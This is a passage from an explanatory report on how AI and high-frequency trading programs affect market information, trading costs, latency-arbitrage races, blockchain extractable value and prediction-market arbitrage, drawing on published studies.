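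This evidence is about analysts, and prices may also reflect information from other sources. Bai and colleagues found that between 1960 and 2010, the share prices of large US companies became better at forecasting earnings three and five years ahead. Both findings can be true if fund managers' own research improved while published forecasts declined. The findings also overlap only partly in time, since much of the improvement in prices came before alternative data was common. If long-term research has been shrinking since then, Bai and colleagues' measure should eventually fall.

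### Programs that disturb one another's learning

Programs that learn to trade from prices also have to learn while other programs are moving those prices. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) studied this in a simulated market based on data for ten large US companies. One, two or five reinforcement-learning traders divided their money between one company's shares and a safe asset. They started with no knowledge of how the market worked, and their orders moved the price. The study compared them with ideal traders who understood the market perfectly.

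The learning traders did improve prices. In the simulation without them, public signals could not predict 86.7 per cent of the variation in returns. A higher figure means that prices already reflect more public information. Five learning traders whose combined money equalled 10 per cent of a company's market value raised this figure by 6.5 per cent, and five ideal traders raised it by 10.1 per cent. Volatility fell by 3.1 per cent with the learning traders and 4.6 per cent with the ideal ones.

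The learning traders did much worse at providing liquidity. When the researchers suddenly increased the supply of a share by 1 per cent, the ideal traders bought heavily because they knew the price would soon recover. The learning traders took the fall in price as a sign that investors had lost interest in the share, and bought less. With five learning traders at the largest size, the market absorbed the shock less well than with no AI traders.

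While they train, these programs try out portfolios at random, which moves the price for reasons unrelated to the company. The others cannot tell this movement from one caused by real news. To measure the damage, the researchers trained the same kind of program among ideal traders, then tested both versions in the same market. The version trained among ideal traders earned returns up to 2.8 per cent higher, though the difference was 0.2 per cent with only two traders and little money.

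A stricter comparison gives a smaller effect. In the largest market, the learning traders' return was 3.0 percentage points below the ideal traders' return. Other programs' experimenting during training added 1.0 point to this shortfall, and the difficulty of learning a good strategy, even against opponents who had stopped experimenting, added 2.9. The rival programs also left more opportunities unused, which reduced the shortfall by 0.9 points. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the limits of the learning method.

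The simulated programs tried every portfolio from holding none of the share to investing everything in it, which a real firm would hardly allow with its own money. Gufler and colleagues accept that the set-up may exaggerate how much programs learn while trading live, but point out that firms retrain on market data that rivals' programs helped create. The experiment also excludes informed traders who learn to hold back. Every signal was public, so it tests how well programs use known information, not whether they find new information.

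### When nobody can tell what a price means

Investors and managers can learn from a price only if they know roughly how information gets into it. In the model of Grossman and Stiglitz, traders who do no research can learn from the price because they have watched it long enough to know how it relates to what the asset later pays. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference, the Princeton economist Brunnermeier (2026) argues that AI traders could break this connection.

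Suppose a company announces a new factory and its shares fall 5 per cent. If analysts did the selling, the managers can reasonably conclude that investors doubt the plan. If programs did the selling, and nobody can explain their reasoning in human terms, the fall could reflect doubt about the factory, a pattern in the trading data, or an adjustment to some other holding. The price may contain a lot of information, but the managers can't recover it. Brunnermeier adds that the interaction of many such programs would be even harder to interpret than any one program.

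He expects less sophisticated traders to withdraw in that case, since they could no longer rely on prices to reflect what better-informed traders know. Passive investing would also become less appealing, because it depends on other people to set sensible prices.

His own example of aspirin suggests a reply. Doctors used it for about seventy years before anyone explained how it worked, and this was safe enough because its effects did not change. People could likewise rely on prices without understanding the trading behind them. Bai and colleagues could measure how well share prices forecast earnings without knowing who had traded or why. So opaque traders are a problem mainly if they change their behaviour so often that past prices are no longer a guide. Brunnermeier thinks AI traders may well do so, since they adapt and their strategies differ, but he presents this as a bad scenario to prepare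 for and thinks the advantages of AI probably outweigh its risks.

A stable statistical relationship is enough for an investor choosing a portfolio, but a manager who wants to know which of five projects the market dislikes needs some idea of the reason.

### Programs that read the news

Language models can also draw information from company reports and news, which earlier programs handled crudely. The ChatGPT outages suggest that investors already use them for this. But a trader who reads the news with a widely available model has an advantage only until others do the same. When the cost of reading falls, more traders become informed and each gains less, as in the model of Grossman and Stiglitz.

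This seems to happen quickly in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. On the Atlanta Fed panel, Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and research fellow at MIT, described AI-written programs on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket that keep generating new strategies as old ones fail. He said profitable opportunities there disappear about as fast as they emerge. He gave the example of a market where people bet on which words the US defence secretary would use at a press conference. They bet too much on words they had heard before, so a trader could make money by betting against every word on the list.

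This is an anecdote from small and unusual markets, but it is a very pure case of foreknowledge. Everyone learns the answer when the press conference ends, and knowing it an hour earlier doesn't change what anyone produces. Hirshleifer gave a similar example in which a horse race costs 100 dollars to stage and knowing which horse is fastest is worth 5 dollars to society. An owner who expects to win 90 dollars in bets would not pay for the race alone, but several owners, each sure of their own horse, will pay for it together. Programs with different forecasts can support spending on predictions in the same way.

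For ordinary shares, most published results do not establish whether the gains last. Many of the tests that Xia and colleagues reviewed did not report explicit trading costs, which a strategy that trades on every headline incurs often. The signal may also be unreliable in a crisis. Kedrosky's team gave language models disguised versions of seven financial upheavals, from the Great Depression to the interest-rate scares since 2022. The models tended to underreact to real crises and overreact to trivial events. Kedrosky called the work experimental, but if the pattern holds, prices that depend on such models would contain the least information when investors needed it most.

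### Companies nobody follows

Cheap analysis should add the most useful information about companies that get little research. Suppose investors could make 5,000 dollars a year by knowing what a small company is really worth, but a proper study costs 20,000. Nobody will do the study, even if the market has valued the company badly. If a language model can do most of the work for 200 dollars, the study becomes worth paying for. For a large company that fifty analysts already follow, the same tool may only help investors work out a few minutes sooner what they would have worked out anyway. Grossman and Stiglitz's formula also suggests that the gain is largest where there was least information.

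Several things could prevent this. Shares in small companies usually have wide spreads, so an investor who finds a mispriced share may not be able to profit after trading costs. A model that reads only public filings cannot find what the company left out of them. Foucault also warns that the best AI tools need heavy spending on computers and skilled staff, which favours large firms that move first and may give them more market power. Those firms will look first at large companies, where they can invest the most money.

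The evidence is not yet conclusive. Bai and colleagues studied large companies, so their result does not show whether the share prices of small ones have improved. Weller's method could show whether the share prices of little-followed companies now reflect more of the news before it is announced than they did before language models became common.

Lenders may benefit from AI research sooner than traders. A bank can use AI to study a small company before making a loan even if there is no liquid market in the company's shares. Because the bank doesn't trade on its research, rival programs can't copy it by watching trades. The bank keeps most of the profit from being right, and it uses what it learns to decide whether the company gets the money.

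## When do automated market makers make trading cheaper?

Good information is worth little to an investor if trading costs use up the profit from it. Those costs depend largely on market makers, and most market makers in shares are now fast computer programs.

### What the spread has to cover

Besides fees and equipment, a market maker has two costs to recover. One comes from holding shares it didn't want. Suppose it buys 5,000 shares at $99.90 when the midpoint is $100, and the midpoint falls to $99.60 before a buyer arrives. It has lost 30 cents a share, or $1,500. To avoid this, a market maker with too many shares lowers both its buying and selling prices, which attracts buyers and sends sellers elsewhere. A program that watches several exchanges can also find the next buyer sooner.

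The other cost is adverse selection, which Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom modelled in 1985. Suppose a share is worth either 101 or 99, with equal probability. Of every 100 traders who arrive, 10 know the true value and trade on it. The other 90 trade for their own reasons, half of them buying and half selling. If the share is worth 101, 55 of the 100 traders buy, and if it is worth 99, only 45 do. So when someone asks to buy, the chance that the share is worth 101 is 55 per cent, and its expected value is

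0.55 × 101 + 0.45 × 99 = 100.10.

A market maker that sells at 100.10 breaks even, and so does one that buys at 99.90. The break-even spread is therefore 20 cents. The 90 uninformed traders each pay 10 cents on average, 9 dollars in all, and the 10 informed traders each gain 90 cents, also 9 dollars. More generally, if a fraction μ of traders is informed and the true value lies a distance d from the midpoint, the half-spread s must satisfy

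(1 − μ) × s = μ × (d − s), which gives s = μ × d.

Suppose that 6 of the 10 informed traders know nothing special about the company and have only seen a related futures price move a moment before the market maker changes its quote. A program that reads the futures price can change the quote before they arrive, and then they have no reason to trade. Of the remaining 94 traders, 4 are informed, so the half-spread falls to 4/94 of a dollar, or 4.3 cents, and the full spread falls from 20 cents to 8.5 cents.

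Most of this improvement is a transfer. The 90 uninformed traders together save about 5.20 dollars, nearly all of the 5.40 dollars that the six fast traders used to take. The total gain rises only if the lower cost brings in new trades worth more than the program costs to run. But if the traders who accept quotes get faster and the market maker doesn't, μ rises and the spread widens.

### New York's switch to automatic quotes

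Until 2003, clerks on the New York Stock Exchange entered the best bid and offer for each share by hand and could barely keep up. The exchange then introduced autoquote, software that published a new quote whenever the standing orders changed. It switched over six large shares on 29 January 2003, more than 200 others during the next two months, and all the rest on 27 May. Because the rollout was staggered, *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) could compare shares that already had autoquote with shares still waiting for it.

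The researchers couldn't see which orders came from programs, so they counted electronic messages (orders, cancellations and trade reports) relative to the value traded. Messages rose by about 50 per cent in the most active fifth of shares, far more than human traders are likely to have added. Among the largest companies, the quoted half-spread narrowed by 0.50 basis points and the effective half-spread by 0.17. The effective half-spread averaged about 3.6 basis points, so an investor trading 10,000 dollars saved 17 cents on a cost of roughly 3.60 dollars.

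Price impact fell sharply, as it would in the Glosten–Milgrom example if market makers avoided trades at out-of-date prices. But the realised half-spread rose, so liquidity providers earned more per trade. This surprised the researchers, who had expected programs to lower those earnings by competing with the exchange's own dealers. Their explanation is that few firms had good programs in 2003 and new ones took time to build, so the early firms could keep part of the savings as rent.

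The quantity on offer at the best price also fell, by about 4 per cent for every 10 per cent that the quoted spread narrowed. Hendershott and colleagues calculate that a large buyer would still save money unless the spread on the last 4 per cent of the order was 240 per cent wider than before. They found no reliable effect for the smallest companies, perhaps because nearly all of them switched on the last day, which left few for comparison.

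### One firm and a new exchange

Chi-X, an electronic exchange, opened in April 2007 to compete with Euronext for trading in Dutch shares. It won 1 or 2 per cent of trades until one high-frequency firm started trading on both exchanges that summer, and then Chi-X's share rose above 10 per cent. Menkveld (2010), in *High Frequency Trading and the New-Market Makers*, found the firm in anonymous records by pairing trader codes from the two exchanges. One code's holdings kept drifting up while the other's drifted down by the same amount, and their combined holdings returned to around zero by the end of most days.

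The firm took part in 14.4 per cent of all trades in these shares. In about four out of five of its trades, someone else accepted its offer. On an average trade it earned 1.55 euros from the spread after fees and lost 0.68 euros on the shares it held, leaving a profit of 0.88 euros (the figures are rounded). Positions that it closed within five seconds made money, while positions that lasted more than a minute generally lost it. This is what we would expect from a market maker that earns the spread and loses some of it to inventory costs and adverse selection. A firm that made its money by trading against other people's out-of-date quotes would show the opposite pattern.

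The spread on Dutch shares fell by about half compared with Belgian shares, which also traded on Euronext but did not trade on Chi-X until April 2008. The firm was responsible for only part of this drop, because the new exchange also brought lower fees and started a price war between clearing houses, which guarantee trades until payment. On 24 and 31 December 2007 the firm was almost absent, yet spreads stayed narrow, which suggests that rivals had followed it into the market.

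The firm couldn't offset a purchase on one exchange against a sale on the other because the exchanges used different clearing houses. Menkveld estimates that it had to tie up about 100 times as much capital. Even so, its annual Sharpe ratio, the return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of that return, was an extremely high 9.35. He attributes this to the risk of building a business around an exchange that might have failed, and expects competition to reduce the ratio. In the published version, *High frequency trading and the new market makers* (2013), he warns that the ratio is very sensitive to assumptions about the cost of capital.

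### Canada's fee on order messages

A 2012 fee change in Canada was something close to the New York experiment in reverse. On 1 April, the market regulator, IIROC, began charging for every order, change and cancellation as well as for trades, at about 0.022 cents a message. Using the regulator's records, Korajczyk and Murphy (2014) found in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* that high-frequency market makers placed about 33 orders for every trade. If they cancelled nearly all the orders that did not trade, the messages for one trade cost about 1.4 cents. Exchanges paid a rebate of 62 to 64 cents when a typical 200-share offer traded, so the fee looks too small to matter, although firms did not know in advance how high it would be because it depended on how many messages everyone else sent.

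Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, compared trading in the shares of 248 large Canadian companies in March and April 2012. From March to April, messages fell by about 30 per cent and bid-ask spreads rose by 9 per cent. Price impact rose by 0.8 basis points, which was more than the rise in the effective half-spread. Market makers therefore charged more for each trade but kept less of what they charged, as one would expect if their quotes were out of date more often.

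The fee applied to every share on the same day, so there was no unaffected group to compare against. Malinova and colleagues adjust for the volatility of US shares, but anything else that happened only in Canada that April would look like an effect of the fee. The New York results make their interpretation more believable, since faster quoting there lowered price impact and slower quoting in Canada raised it.

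The results for small investors are less settled. In the 2013 draft, their cost of trading immediately did not change significantly, although they lost more on their own standing offers. *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2012), another version of the study, reports that small investors paid 9 per cent larger effective spreads. According to Korajczyk and Murphy, a 2018 version also found a significant increase, of 0.9 basis points.

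### What large investors pay

A pension fund that buys in small pieces pushes the price up as it goes, so the spread alone understates its cost. Researchers instead use the implementation shortfall, which is the difference between the average price the fund pays and the midpoint between the bid and ask prices when it started buying.

Korajczyk and Murphy measured this cost for 1.2 million orders of at least 100,000 dollars. On average, investors traded about 57 per cent of an order's shares by accepting offers that others had already posted. After the message fee, the fixed part of the cost rose by 3.0 basis points, but the part that grows with size fell by 14.5 per cent. For an order of size Q, their estimates give

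change in cost = 3.0 − 0.98 × ln(Q / 100,000) basis points.

| Size of order | Change in cost after the fee | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | +3.0 basis points | +30 |
| 1 million | +0.7 | +74 |
| 10 million | −1.5 | −1,513 |

When market makers could update their quotes cheaply, orders smaller than about 2.1 million dollars cost less to trade, and larger ones cost more. Only 7 per cent of orders were larger than that, but they made up about 45 per cent of the value traded.

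After the fee, the traders who saved the most were those whose earlier trades had been the most profitable, presumably because they were well informed. Their price impact fell by 27.5 per cent, while the least successful third of traders saw no significant change. A general shift in market conditions would probably have affected both groups, so the difference makes the fee a more likely cause. It also fits the Glosten–Milgrom model, in which market makers who can recognise informed traders and charge them more can charge everyone else less. This moves money from one group to the other, but the total may also fall if informed traders respond by doing less research, as Weller's results suggest they may.

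Menkveld and Vincent van Kervel used Swedish records from 2011 to 2013 to compare 5,910 orders from four large investors with the trading of ten high-frequency firms. The average order was split into 135 trades. At first the firms traded against the order, selling when the investor bought. If the order went on for hours, they eventually switched to trading in the same direction. Menkveld's summary of the results, *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (2015), puts the average cost of an order at 14 basis points. The cost was under 10 when the firms mostly traded against the order and 22 when they mostly traded with it.

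*High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (Obizhaeva, 2015), which discusses the same study, gives lower figures: 7.4 basis points on average, 4.5 when the firms traded against the order and 12.1 when they traded with it. Menkveld's figures give larger orders more weight, which may explain part of the difference.

Neither gap measures the harm the fast firms did. The published version, *High‐Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2019), found that the firms end up joining the best-informed orders. If a fund is buying because it knows the shares are cheap, the price will probably rise while it buys, whether or not fast traders join in.

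Some trading alongside the investor is also ordinary inventory management. A market maker that sells to a fund may not own the shares and then has to buy them back, often while the fund is still buying. Korajczyk and Murphy found that the main market maker in a share normally reversed 21.6 per cent of a modest position within 15 minutes, but 32.4 per cent while a large order was under way. They attribute the difference to what the market maker had inferred from the order. They may be overstating the role of inference, since a long run of purchases gives the market maker a reason to hurry even if it learns nothing about the company. However, these firms also bought more during large purchases regardless of what they already held, which inventory management doesn't explain.

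### Why an offer can disappear

In 2012 Canada had six exchanges with public order books. Suppose a market maker wants to sell 1,000 shares and offers 1,000 at 100.02 on each of five exchanges, because it doesn't know where the next buyer will turn up. An investor sees 5,000 shares for sale and orders them all. When the investor buys the first 1,000, the market maker raises its other four offers to 100.04 before the rest of the order reaches them. The investor pays 100.036 on average, so with a midpoint of 100 the order costs 3.6 cents a share instead of the 2 cents shown on the screen.

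Traders call this phantom liquidity. A market maker may have a legitimate reason to withdraw the duplicates, because leaving all five offers in place could mean selling five times what it intended. A customer who wants 100 shares benefits from the duplicates, since the good price is available on whichever exchange their broker uses. High-frequency market makers in Canada placed 55.4 per cent of the volume of standing orders but took part in only 31.6 per cent of trading. Much of that gap comes from routine updating as prices move, so it doesn't show how much of the displayed quantity would have vanished when someone tried to buy it.

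Korajczyk and Murphy quote Warren Buffett, who said that fast trading had made big orders more expensive but that small investors had "never had it so good". Their results broadly support this, but many small investors also save through large funds. A teacher may save a few cents when buying shares through an app, while the pension fund that holds most of the teacher's savings pays more on its largest orders.

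### Market makers that learn

The New York, Dutch, Canadian and Swedish results come from real trades between 2002 and 2013. Research on market makers that learn their own rules relies mainly on simulations and recorded prices. Aldridge and colleagues include market making among the uses of reinforcement learning and expect AI agents to improve liquidity, but they describe this improvement as potential.

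Such a program can find the break-even half-spread by experimenting, without data on how many traders are informed. In the Glosten–Milgrom example, it loses 4 dollars on every 100 traders at a half-spread of 6 cents, breaks even at 10 cents, and gains 5 dollars at 15 cents. But a spread wider than break-even is more profitable unless a rival undercuts it, and programs may learn not to undercut one another. Learning can also go wrong when customers most need a market maker. In simulations by Gufler and colleagues, learning traders bought less after a sudden increase in supply, although they were managing portfolios and not quoting prices to customers.

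Recorded prices are an unreliable test of a market-making program because the researcher has to guess which of its offers would have traded. Exchanges fill the oldest orders first at each price. Suppose the records show ten one-share trades at a price the program would have offered. Eight would have earned it 2 cents each, and two, just before the price jumped, would have lost it 5 cents each. A simulation that counts all ten gives a profit of 6 cents. But a program near the back of the queue might have made only three of the profitable trades. It would still have made both losing trades, because the jump clears the whole queue, so it would have lost 4 cents.

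Speed is a more basic obstacle for language-model agents. The Dutch firm could replace a quote within 1.67 milliseconds. A model that needs half a second to answer would take about 300 times as long, which is too slow to compete with it. A firm might instead use the model to set limits for a faster program, such as a wider spread before a court ruling.

A slow model could set prices in a market where each bond trades only a few times a day. If it read a profit warning before the next customer called, it could avoid a loss that it would otherwise have to recover by charging everyone more. This is the same mechanism as in New York, but it remains a conjecture until someone measures what customers pay in such a market with and without the model.

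## What does a race to trade first cost?

Part of every market maker's spread covers its losses to latency arbitrage. Several firms usually see the same public news at the same moment and race to trade at the same out-of-date price, each with its own expensive equipment.

### One price moves and another lags

Suppose the price of the S&P 500 futures contract jumps in Chicago. A fund that holds the same shares trades near New York, where a market maker is still offering it at 100.01. Every firm that watches both markets can see that the fund is now worth about 100.10. Several firms send orders to buy at 100.01, and the market maker sends a message to cancel its offer. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If a buy order arrives first, that buyer gets the shares and makes about 9 cents on each, while the other firms and the market maker get error messages. Traders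 call this sniping. It can happen wherever two prices normally move together, such as those of an option and the share it refers to, or of the same share on two exchanges.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, attribute the profit from trading first to the rules of the exchange. In their model, someone profits even if everyone learns the news at the same instant and owns identical equipment, because the exchange has to process one message first. In the Glosten–Milgrom model, by contrast, informed traders profit from private knowledge.

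In a simplified version of their model, 90 investors each trade 1,000 shares for every 10 pieces of public news. Each piece of news changes the value of a share by 10 cents, and snipers trade 1,000 shares on it. With a half-spread of h cents, investors pay 900 × h dollars in total and snipers take 100 × (10 − h) dollars. The two amounts are equal when h is 1 cent, so investors pay 900 dollars and snipers take the same amount.

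Now suppose five firms are equally fast. One of them quotes prices and the other four try to snipe it. Each wins a fifth of the races, so each sniper makes 180 dollars. The market maker collects 900 dollars from investors and loses 720 to the snipers, so it also makes 180. Competition doesn't push the spread down here, because a market maker that charged less than 1 cent would earn more by sniping instead.

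If the equipment costs each firm 180 dollars over the same period, all five break even, and together they have spent the 900 dollars that investors paid. If it costs 90, five more firms enter and the total is 900 again. Buying a faster connection helps a firm only until its rivals buy one too. Each firm then wins as often as before, and the prize stays the same because its size depends on the news, not on the firms' speed.

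The history of the Chicago–New York trade fits this model. In 2005 a gap between the two prices could last 100 milliseconds. By the time Cochrane (2014) discussed the data, gaps seldom lasted more than 10 milliseconds, but the profit on each gap had not fallen. Firms spent a lot to save those milliseconds. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, cites a 300-million-dollar cable that a private company built in 2010, and traders have since turned to microwave links, which are faster.

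### What failed orders reveal

Races are hard to measure because ordinary market records show only the winner. An order that arrives too late to trade, or a cancellation that arrives too late to cancel, doesn't change the list of standing offers. But the exchange does send the loser an error message. The UK's financial regulator required the London Stock Exchange to hand over all its messages from autumn 2015, including these errors, for the 350 largest UK shares. Aquilina and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days.

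The researchers counted a race when at least two traders tried to act on the same share at the same time, at the same price and on the same side, with at least one succeeding and at least one failing. No two messages arrive at exactly the same instant, so in the main version "the same time" meant that the second trader acted too soon to be responding to the first. The researchers set the cutoff for "too soon" by adding the exchange's processing delay to 29 microseconds (millionths of a second), the fastest reaction in their data. The cutoff averaged about 200 microseconds.

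By this definition, the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. If messages arrived at random, two would fall that close together only once or twice a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 per cent of races the loser's message reached the exchange first, but small random delays in the exchange's computers put the winner's message ahead. The races took up 0.043 seconds of each share's trading day and accounted for 22 per cent of the value traded.

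Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of both the wins and the losses. They took about 80 per cent of the standing offers traded in races but had posted only 42 per cent of them. The most common trade in a race was therefore one of these six firms sniping someone outside the group.

The average race earned the winner about half the smallest possible price step per share, or 2 pounds in all, and about a fifth of races lost the winner money. To find the total cost, the researchers compared each race price with the midpoint ten seconds later, added up the profits and divided them by the value traded. The total came to 0.42 basis points of the value of all trading, or 0.53 basis points of the value traded outside races. The second figure is closer to what other investors pay, because market makers have to recover their losses from trades outside races. The effective half-spread averaged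 about 3.2 basis points, so trading would be about 17 per cent cheaper (0.53 / 3.2) if sniping were impossible and market makers passed on the whole saving.

That percentage depends heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race.

| What counts as a race | Share of value traded | Cost, in basis points of all trading | Saving if races ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more traders within 50 microseconds | 9.8% | 0.20 | 7.0% |
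| Three or more traders, main time limit | 12.3% | 0.29 | 10.4% |
| Two or more traders, main time limit | 21.5% | 0.42 | 16.7% |
| Two or more traders within 500 microseconds | 34.9% | 0.60 | 28.1% |
| Two or more traders within 3 milliseconds | 43.7% | 0.74 | 41.6% |

A short time limit misses firms that were racing with slower equipment, while a long one may include traders who were only responding to the first trade. The main estimate of 17 per cent is a reasonable compromise, but I would not treat it as precise.

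 A wrong guess about the time limit matters far more than sampling error does.

To estimate the prize worldwide, Aquilina and colleagues multiplied the 0.42 basis points by the value of shares traded on the world's exchanges in 2018, which gave 4.8 billion dollars a year. The estimate ranges from 2.3 to 8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined. They assumed that races make up the same share of trading everywhere as they did in London, although the US market, for example, is split among many more exchanges. The trading data were also inconsistent, since some exchanges seem to have included opening and closing auctions, which have no such races and would inflate the estimate. The estimate also leaves out private trading venues and all futures, bonds and currencies, which would raise it.

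Most of the 5 billion dollar prize could be a transfer. The market as a whole loses what firms spend to win the prize, plus the trades that wider spreads prevent, and the London data measure neither. In the model of Budish and colleagues, firms spend the whole prize, but only because new firms keep entering until nobody makes a profit. Six firms win most of the races, so entry may be harder than the model assumes, and part of the prize is probably rent. Some of the spending is a transfer too. If an exchange charges more for a place beside its computers than the place costs to provide, the difference is rent for the exchange.

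### Small prizes and faster corrections

The writer Michael Lewis has called the market "rigged", while a lobbyist for high-frequency traders called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth". Aquilina and colleagues find some truth in both views. An investor who trades 10,000 pounds' worth of shares pays about 53 pence towards the races, which few households would notice. A fund that trades a billion pounds' worth pays about 53,000 pounds. Whether the races are wasteful depends mainly on the total spending and what it achieves, not on the size of each prize.

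The more serious defence of races is that the winning trade brings prices into line by removing an out-of-date one. But the market maker was often trying to remove that price too, and the losing messages correct nothing. By Hirshleifer's test, closing a price gap after 10 milliseconds instead of 100 has very little value.

Speed also protects market makers. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) contrasts the arms-race theory with a model by Jovanovic and Menkveld, in which traders who can update their quotes quickly lose less to others, offer better prices and so make more trades possible. New York's switch to automatic quotes in 2003 fits that model. But in London in 2015, a cancellation came first in only about 10 per cent of races. The six leading firms tried to cancel in 35 per cent of the races over their own offers, against 8 per cent for other firms, so speed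 gave them some protection. When someone traded against them in a race, though, they lost 1.7 basis points on average, almost as much as the 1.9 that slower firms lost.

Aquilina and colleagues add that most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms competed over microseconds. The switch from clerks to computers seems to have helped investors far more than the small gains in speed that came later.

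### Buying a place in the queue

Races to trade first also happen on blockchains, which are shared records of transactions kept by many computers. New transactions enter in batches called blocks. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, a new block appears every 12 seconds. Whoever assembles a block decides the order of its transactions, and the profit available from controlling that order is called maximal extractable value. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the subject, describes how maximal extractable value grew from a worry about the network's stability into a multi-billion-dollar industry.

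Much of this profit comes from out-of-date prices. Many blockchain exchanges set prices with a formula instead of a market maker's offers. People deposit two currencies in a pool, and the price depends on the amounts in it. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 units of ether, Ethereum's currency, and 3 million dollars in digital tokens. The price of ether in the pool is then 3,000 dollars. The formula keeps the product of the two amounts constant. If the price on an ordinary exchange rises to 3,060.30, a trader can put 30,000 dollars into the pool, take out about 9.9 ether and sell it elsewhere for 30,300. The pool's price is now also 3,060.30, and the trader has made 300 dollars before fees.

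This correction is more useful than the one in London, because a pool can't cancel its offer, so its price stays wrong until somebody trades. The 300 dollars is a transfer from the people who deposited money in the pool. They have to recover it from trading fees, much as a market maker recovers its losses from the spread.

Searchers, the traders who look for these opportunities, pay the block's builder to put their transaction first. If five searchers are competing for the same 300 dollars, they may bid nearly all of it. Their bids transfer money to the builder, whereas laying a faster cable uses up labour and materials, so selling first place can waste less than racing for it. Searchers still have to pay for price feeds and software, and keep money on both exchanges.

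*Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025) estimates that 19 large searchers made $233.8 million this way from 7.2 million trades between August 2023 and March 2025, or about $32 a trade. Three of them made about three-quarters of the total. Searchers that worked with a single builder passed most of the money on to it and sometimes made a loss, while those that used several builders kept more. The totals are uncertain because half of each trade happens on an ordinary exchange, where outsiders can't see it.

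Block building is concentrated too. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) found that a small group of builders produced 87 per cent of builder-made blocks on another blockchain, BNB Smart Chain. A group that small can probably keep much of searchers' payments as rent.

Some extractable value comes from trades that correct no price. A searcher who sees someone's purchase waiting for the next block can buy just before it and sell just after, which only makes that person pay more.

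### Prices that don't add up

Programs also race to trade on prediction markets, but more slowly. A contract there pays 1 dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If exactly one of three candidates must win an election, contracts on all three together pay 1 dollar. If they cost 40, 35 and 22 cents, a program can buy the set for 97 cents and make a guaranteed 3 cents.

Estimates of how much traders earn from this differ widely. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) put it at about $40 million on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, from April 2024 to April 2025. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) used stricter rules and found only $291,424 for the same year, and $1.12 million over its whole sample.

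The two studies count different things. Gebele and colleagues required a trader either to assemble a complete set within ten minutes, or to buy contracts and convert them through Polymarket's tool within about ten seconds. The earlier study grouped purchases over about half an hour and accepted some incomplete sets. It also counted $10.6 million from gaps between the "yes" and "no" contracts on a single outcome. When Gebele and colleagues checked a week of live data from May 2026, they found only 20 such gaps, which looked like errors in the data feed. Their stricter rules must miss some real arbitrage, but the earlier study's larger figure probably includes a good deal of ordinary betting.

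How quickly prices come back into line depends partly on how soon traders can get their money out. Polymarket's tool immediately converts a set of "no" contracts into cash, plus "yes" contracts on any remaining outcomes. It can't do the reverse, so a trader who buys a complete set of "yes" contracts has to wait until the event is over to be paid. In hours sampled from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 profitable gaps on the "yes" side and only 36 on the "no" side.

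The price correction gives people very little information, because anyone who sees three chances that add up to 97 per cent can rescale them without help. The 3-cent gain comes from whoever sold too cheaply, and the main costs are software and the money tied up until the event. The trade looks close to a pure transfer, though it costs little to carry out.

Price corrections between contracts on different questions can be more informative. A contract on a team winning the championship should never cost more than one on the same team reaching the final. If few people trade the second contract, a program that links the two can carry information from the busy market to the quiet one. Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Combinatorial Arbitrage in Prediction Markets*, found 1.9 million such logical relations among more than 255,000 contracts, partly by analysing the wording of their rules. A simulated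 trader who took every opportunity in Polymarket's recorded offers earned 3.5 per cent a week after spreads and fees. Because that trader never lost a race to a rival, the figure is a better measure of how inconsistent the prices were than of the return anyone could expect.

### From cables to computing power

As far as anyone has measured, AI has not replaced speed in the share market. The London data come from 2015, before today's language models existed, and no language model can answer within 10 microseconds. AI could still matter before the race begins, by finding which prices tend to follow which. A firm that finds such a link first has no rivals in trading on it until others find it too.

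The evidence from prediction markets is more direct. Shi and colleagues found that gaps lasted longer and attracted fewer traders where the relation was harder to discover or the trade was harder to carry out, as one would expect if analysis were scarcer than speed. Language models make that analysis easier, and others can copy the results quickly. Kedrosky told the Atlanta Fed panel that betting against every word on a press-conference list stopped being profitable about two hours after the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about it, when many AI-written programs started making the same bets.

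Cheaper entry does not by itself reduce the waste. In the example with the 900-dollar prize, if AI cut the cost of entering from 180 dollars to 18, fifty firms would enter instead of five, and together they would still spend 900 dollars. If the best models need costly computers and staff, as Foucault expects, fewer firms will enter and they will keep more of the prize as rent.

But competition may shrink the profit from each gap, depending on how the gap arises. News in Chicago opens the whole 10-cent gap at once, so more racers don't make it smaller. Prices on a prediction market can drift apart gradually as people place bets, so a program that waits for a 3-cent gap loses to one that trades at 1 cent. This may be why the typical profit on a Polymarket conversion fell from about 1 dollar in mid-2024 to 8 cents in early 2026, while the profit on each gap between Chicago and New York held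 up. Gebele and colleagues think the fall is consistent with growing competition but warn that the mix of markets also changed. The ten most successful accounts still made about 75 per cent of the profit from conversions.

Whether spending on models is less wasteful than spending on cables depends on how long the price gap would otherwise have lasted. If one program finds an inconsistency between the prices of two contracts a week before anyone else would have, people who rely on those prices get more accurate ones for that week. But when fifty programs find it within the same minute, forty-nine of their owners have paid for analysis that made no difference to the price.

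## Can trading agents learn not to compete?

Races to trade at out-of-date prices waste money because too many firms chase the same profit. But programs that repeatedly trade in the same market may learn to compete less, which raises their profits at other investors' expense.

### Two traders who could hold back

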